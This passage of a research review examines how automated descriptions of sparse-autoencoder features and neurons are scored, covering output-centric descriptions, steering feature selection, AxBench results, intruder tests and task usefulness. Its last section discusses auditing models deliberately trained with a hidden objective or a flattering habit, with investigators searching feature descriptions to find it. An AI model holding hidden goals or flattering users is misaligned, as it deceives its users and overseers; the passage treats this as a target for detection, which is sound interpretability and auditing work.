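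- **VocabProj** needs no passages. It converts the feature's direction v into a score for every token in the vocabulary, w = W_U · LayerNorm(v), where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into predictions. The explainer sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- **TokenChange** raises the feature's activation while the model reads 32 short random passages, and shows the explainer which tokens' scores changed most.

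The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, GPT-4o mini was given the description and three sets of text, one generated while amplifying the described feature and two while amplifying random features. The description passed if GPT-4o mini picked the set generated with the described feature, which random guessing would do a third of the time.

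For autoencoder features from the main internal state of Gemma 2 2B, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed at random, it recognised the right set for about 24% of features from MaxAct descriptions and 35% from VocabProj ones. A description of when a feature fires therefore contains some information about its effect. Neither recognition rate is high, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and the judge may have caused some of the failures.

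The order reversed on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MaxAct descriptions passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.0% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj. An enhanced version of MaxAct, which writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest simulation score, passed 89.8% of the time. Selecting by simulation score thus improved predictions of when neurons fire, but on the output test the selected descriptions still predicted effects less well than output-based ones.

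Descriptions that combined all three methods generally did best on both tests. On the Gemma features, the best combination passed the output test about 66% of the time. Combining the methods may help because they provide different information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features and compared by hand the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

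*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same work, describes a feature that fires on words for events, such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral". The tokens it favours in the output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Together, the input and output descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "election year", which neither would suggest alone.

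Output descriptions can also help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and used VocabProj and TokenChange to create 1,600 prompts for each. Of the features from the model's main internal state, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9.1% of those from the outputs of its neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single token after the start-of-text marker. Some of these features might have fired on random tokens too, so the result is only moderate evidence that the output descriptions were right. It does show that a feature can seem inactive because of the text researchers happened to use.

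These methods describe a feature's effects through the model's vocabulary, so they may work badly for a feature that tracks something without a natural word for it, such as a token's position in the text.

### Choosing features for steering

A common way to steer a model is to find a feature whose description names the desired concept and raise its activation. This assumes that a feature that fires on a concept also promotes it. Arad and colleagues tested this assumption without written descriptions, representing each feature by the 20 tokens its direction promotes most, calculated as in VocabProj.

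A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they raised the feature's activation sharply while the model read "In my experience,". They then took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions and calculated

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between P with and without the change.

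Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 autoencoder features across all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model, and high output scores were common in the last third. Middle layers had low scores on both. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two.

About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from a starting value between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of tokens.

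AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, provides a more independent check. It uses a language model to rate how well steered text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives average ratings for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues' run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
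| The same run, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, AxBench's published result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure comes from comparing their filtered results with AxBench's published ones. Filtering improved the ratings from their own unfiltered run by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts paired with the rejected features, so the remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards. The results are still good evidence that briefly testing a feature's effect helps in choosing features for steering. Prompting the model was still about twice as effective as steering with the filtered features.

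*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined another common approach, ranking features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour. Across several steering methods and tasks, the top-ranked features were not the best choice. Features with directions similar to that of a feature that detects the behaviour tended to steer about as well as that feature. An autoencoder can split one concept among several such neighbours, so a ranking by correlation could include one and miss the others. In the GPT-2 XL test, token correlation was far better than random selection, so correlation seems useful as a first filter, but the effect of changing a feature still has to be tested directly.

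### Descriptions built from weights and circuits

A description of a feature's effect still leaves out how the model computes the feature. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to include some of this by building descriptions from the model's weights and from the connections between its parts. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of a whole layer of neurons. In its simplest form, the contribution of an earlier feature j to a later feature i at a token is

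aⱼ × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where aⱼ is the earlier feature's activation, dⱼ is the direction it adds to the model's state and eᵢ is the direction that activates the later feature. If aⱼ is 4 and dⱼ · eᵢ is 0.5, the contribution is 2. The activation depends on the text, but dⱼ · eᵢ depends only on the weights.

Their first method, WeightLens, looks for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps the ones that activate the feature. This method doesn't need a large body of text or an explainer model, but it only works for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. On FADE's measures of clarity and responsiveness, these descriptions matched or beat descriptions based on activating passages,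 but they scored lower on purity. Where WeightLens failed, descriptions based on activating passages also tended to be poor.

CircuitLens, the second method, handles features that depend on context. It finds the earlier tokens that contributed to the activation through the model's attention and hides the rest of the passage from the explainer. It also marks the words in the model's output that the feature influenced. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to help the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Some of these words come several tokens after the feature fires, so a test of only the next token would miss part of the effect.

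FADE's faithfulness scores were low for every method in *Circuit Insights*, both the usual one and those that use this extra information, though scores rose somewhat in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the model has enough redundancy for other features to make up for a change to one. They suggest changing groups of features or whole circuits instead, much as the GPT-2 XL researchers had to change many neurons together. Without that experiment, it is unclear how much redundancy and wrong descriptions each contribute to the low scores. CircuitLens can't settle this, because it estimates contributions while treating the model's attention patterns and other non-linear steps as fixed.

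### Whether input and output descriptions compete

Input descriptions cover the text that activates a feature and output descriptions cover its effect on what the model writes, so two descriptions of the same feature can differ and both be correct. For example, "events" and "units of time" were both correct for the "election year" feature. A researcher has to choose between the two kinds only when each feature gets a single short label or a single score, and the choice then depends on whether the aim is to find text or to steer the model. DAFI, the agent mentioned earlier, describes both.

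An input description can sometimes help to predict an effect indirectly. Arad and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they raised its activation moderately, the model wrote about a teacher, and when they raised it further, the model repeated "school". It behaved as though "primary" had just appeared in its input. Someone could have predicted this result by asking which words usually follow "primary", but not by expecting the model to write "primary" itself.

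Other features show a similar pattern. For example, steering with a feature whose list begins with "contact" made the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues compared the first token on each feature's list with the words that steering produced. When a feature had an input score of at least 0.1, the two tended to occur together in ordinary text more often than for other features. This comparison covered only 100 to 200 pairs of tokens per model, and it doesn't show whether the same is true of features whose activating text has no simple pattern, such as the one for reputation.

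## Whether high-scoring descriptions help people and practical tasks

People read feature descriptions because they want to do something with a model, such as making it write about a subject or finding out why it misbehaves. A description is useful for a task if a person or program does the task better with it than without it, with everything else the same. In symbols, usefulness is

U = S_with − S_without

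where S is the rate of success at the task. Suppose reviewers see passages that activate a feature and then predict whether it will fire on new ones. If they are right 70% of the time with the passages alone and 80% of the time when they also have the description, its usefulness is 10 percentage points. If the pattern is already obvious from the passages, even a perfect description has a usefulness of zero.

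| Task | How a description could help | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a feature for a concept | Someone searches the descriptions for the concept | Choosing the feature with labelled examples |
| Predicting a feature's behaviour on new inputs | A reader works out from the description whether it will fire | Reading passages that activate the feature |
| Steering | Someone uses the descriptions to choose which feature to raise | Asking for the concept in the prompt |
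| Finding a hidden flaw in a model | An investigator looks for descriptions that suggest unexpected behaviour | Reading the model's outputs or training data |

When one of these tasks goes badly, the cause may be the description, a feature that is unsuited to the task however it is described, or a problem elsewhere in the tool, such as the strength of the steering.

### Judging a feature without a description

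Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test to evaluate features without their descriptions. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to pick out the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature about equally strongly, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. For the "don't stop" feature, one of the four might contain "the rain won't stop", and the intruder might contain "the bakery opens at six". A judge who guessed at random would find the intruder 20% of the time.

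The human test covered 56 features from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top of the activation range. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores across the features correlated closely with people's (Spearman correlation of 0.85), although people usually scored higher.

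This is fairly good evidence that people can recognise many features from examples alone. However, the human judges were the researchers, who have more experience with such features than most people. The layout may also have helped them. Marks showed which tokens activated the feature, while the intruder had a similar number of marks on random tokens. A judge could have noticed that the intruder's marks fell on odd words, a cue similar to those Chen found in fuzzing tests.

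The intruder test can help explain a low description score. If judges find the intruder easily but the description scores poorly on detection, the feature has a recognisable pattern and the description probably misses it. If judges also can't find the intruder, a better description is less likely to help. The test can still underrate a polysemantic feature, because four passages may each show a different meaning.

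Researchers can also use the test on models that don't process language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to 141 features of a model that predicts the structure of proteins. For 61 of them, accuracy was significantly above the guessing level, though about seven could have passed by chance. The study used a stricter standard, counting a feature as interpretable only if accuracy was at least 50%.

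Paulo and Belrose's result also suggests a baseline for usefulness. If people can already predict a feature's behaviour from a few passages, a description helps only if they predict it better with one. Boggust and colleagues' study of 24 AI experts can't show whether they do, because it compared two ways of writing descriptions and gave every participant a description.

In another version of the intruder test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. Text that activates a feature weakly is therefore often recognisably different from text that activates it strongly, as with the "buffer" feature.

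### What raters miss when they see only the strongest examples

Human studies of descriptions have usually shown raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall but not precision. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used inputs from the whole activation range. It studied neurons in two image classifiers, so its numbers may not apply to language models, but showing only top examples has the same weakness in both cases.

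Raters saw a description and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the described concept. The researchers calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations. Labelling a whole set of 50,000 images would have cost about $600 per description, so they chose 180 images for each description, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, and weighted the answers to correct for this choice. Three raters judged each image. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, produced by five methods for 100 neurons in each model, and cost $2,160.

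The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, most of the images they selected would therefore be false matches, as with scorers and rare features, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to allow for such errors. If 5% of images contain the concept and all three raters select an image, the odds that it really contains the concept are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.77 / 0.23)³ ≈ 2

which is a probability of about 66%. A simple majority vote would have treated the concept as definitely present.

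The best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2, and two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to descriptions that were too specific because they covered only the strongest activations. Raters who saw only the images that produced those activations could have approved these descriptions. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different. A description that raters approve could therefore leave out most of what the neuron does.

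The best method in this comparison, Linear Explanations, had an advantage because it used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to write its descriptions, and the researchers also used SigLIP to interpret the raters' answers. When they interpreted the answers without SigLIP, the method's lead over the runner-up on one of the two classifiers fell from 0.088 to 0.008. It still came first on both classifiers, as it had in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), so the ranking may be right even if the size of the lead isn't.

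### Finding a feature for a concept

The correlation measures whether a description is accurate. The same researchers also tested the descriptions on a practical task, which was to find neurons in one of the classifiers that could recognise classes from other image collections. For each class, a program chose the neuron whose description was most similar to the class name, and the researchers measured how well that neuron's activation picked out images of the class. Every method described the same neurons, so any difference in success between methods came from the descriptions.

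Linear Explanations did best of the four methods tested on all three collections. On one with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, its average AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.697 for the worst method. On a collection of scenes, it beat the runner-up by only 0.001, and a method with a higher description score did worse than one with a lower score. This is some evidence that more accurate descriptions help people find the right neuron, but four methods are too few to show how much a better score helps.

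*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test with language models, using 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it. The test also contained ordinary responses without the concept, and near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

They chose an autoencoder feature for each concept in two ways. They either took the feature whose description was the concept, or ignored the descriptions and took the feature that best separated 144 labelled training examples. The table compares both with simpler methods on detecting the concept (measured by AUROC) and steering the model towards it (rated from 0 to 2).

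| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's state | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | – |
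| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

On detection, features chosen by description had an AUROC of 0.695, which was 0.247 lower than the difference between averages. Choosing features with labelled examples closed 0.222 of that gap, or about 90%. Both comparisons used the same autoencoders and test data, so the autoencoders usually contained a good detector for the concept, but the descriptions pointed to a different feature. Most of the gap therefore came from choosing features by their descriptions, though someone who saw only the 0.695 might have blamed the autoencoders.

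Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions were part of the problem, because they often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Even so, 0.695 is well above chance on a test that included near misses, so the descriptions contained useful information for choosing features.

A linear probe trained on the same 144 examples would have done slightly better than the autoencoders, so the comparison doesn't show that autoencoders are the best way to detect a concept. Counting words was almost as good as the best autoencoder feature, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from GPT-4o mini's vocabulary. The methods ranked similarly when the researchers added ordinary text until only about 1% of examples contained the concept.

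Some tests of autoencoders don't use descriptions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines sparse probing, in which researchers train a classifier on a small number of features. *SAEBench* includes sparse probing alongside its description score and other tests, such as removing knowledge from a model. Sparse probing tests how well features work as inputs to a classifier. It doesn't test their descriptions, or whether a person could find the right features by reading them.

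### Steering with described features

Better detection didn't lead to better steering in *AxBench*. Choosing features with labelled examples raised detection by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering rating. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of autoencoder feature. More accurate descriptions of when features fire might therefore have fixed most of the detection problem but done little for steering.

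The way *AxBench* calculates its steering rating also affects these results. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the judge's separate ratings for the concept (C), following the instructions (I) and fluency (F),

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore gets the same overall rating as gibberish. In the first case the feature may have the wrong description, while in the second the steering may be too strong, so researchers need the separate ratings to tell which part failed.

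Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They predicted that a post had a given tag if a feature fired on more than a certain share of its tokens, and then measured how well the feature matched the tag with

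F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts that have the tag and that the feature correctly identifies, FP is the number it wrongly identifies, and FN is the number it misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, if 1% of posts have the tag, w is about 10, so a false match counts about ten times as much as a missed post. This favours features that rarely fire without the tag, even if they miss some of the posts that have it.

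Jørgensen and Hansen removed rare tags and features that barely affected the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags from each website. On several websites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. In *AxBench*, LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model, while autoencoder features scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap between prompting and steering mostly disappeared when the output was rated only on how well it included the concept.

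Part of the improvement came from choosing better features, not just from better wording. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the selected features still steered better than random features when both had Neuronpedia descriptions. Their check of whether each feature affected the output made only a modest difference, so matching features to tags by when they fire seems to have found many that also promote the tagged subject.

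This result is encouraging for descriptions based on when features fire, but it comes from the best 50 matches per website. *AxBench* took its concepts from a broad list of descriptions without first checking that the features matched them well. The two studies are compatible, since a typical description may be a poor guide to steering even though the best matches between features and labelled data are a good one. The judge may also have caused some failures, because Jørgensen and Hansen found outputs that matched the tag or a closely related subject but still scored 0 on whether they included the concept.

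*Does higher interpretability imply better utility* compared 90 autoencoders by their average description scores, using the test from *SAEBench*, and their average steering ratings, using the test from *AxBench*. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher description score also had the higher steering rating, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

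The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative for those with several hundred, but each group had only 15 autoencoders. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the overall correlation fell to about zero. They conclude that description scores are at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. That seems too strong because, according to their outline of the method, the second analysis used the gain from selection rather than the final steering rating, and an autoencoder that already steers well has less room to gain.

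Neither correlation shows whether a better description of a particular feature would help someone use that feature to steer the model. An autoencoder could have a high average description score because its features are simple, even if the explainer is mediocre. To measure the effect of the description, researchers would have to compare descriptions with different scores for the same feature.

### Searching for a hidden flaw

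None of these benchmarks tests whether descriptions help investigators find a flaw they haven't been told about. Researchers can test this with an audit, in which they train a model to have a hidden objective or a bad habit and ask investigators to find it. The investigators might search the feature descriptions for words such as "deception" or "flattery", or run the model on suspicious prompts and read the descriptions of the features that fire.

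A description can be useful in this kind of search even if it would be a poor definition. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features, five of which are relevant to a model's tendency to flatter users. If a search of the descriptions returns 80 features, including four of the five, only 5% of the results are relevant. But the investigator can check 80 features by hand, and one good lead may be enough. It wouldn't matter much if a feature described as "compliments" fired only on insincere ones, because the investigator would see this in the passages where it fired.

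A description that is too narrow is more harmful than one that is too broad. If a feature responds to flattery in general but its description mentions only compliments about clothes, a search for flattery might miss it, and the investigator would have no reason to look at the passages that activate it. Balanced accuracy is better at detecting overly narrow descriptions than overly broad ones, so a detection score is a better guide for this kind of search than for deciding exactly what a feature represents.

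A successful audit wouldn't show that the descriptions helped investigators find the model's flaw. They might find it by talking to the model or reading its training data, and then notice a feature whose description fits. A failed audit would be just as hard to interpret, because the autoencoder might have no feature for the flaw, or the investigators might have searched for the wrong words. A fair test would give different groups of investigators the same model and features, along with either the real descriptions, descriptions shuffled among the features, or only the passages that activate each feature. If the groups with real and shuffled descriptions did equally well, the real descriptions would have added nothing, even if both groups found the flaw.

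None of the studies described here isolates the effect of a description's score on success at a task. The search for image neurons comes closest because it varied only the descriptions. However, it compared the average scores of four methods and used a program instead of a person to do the searching.
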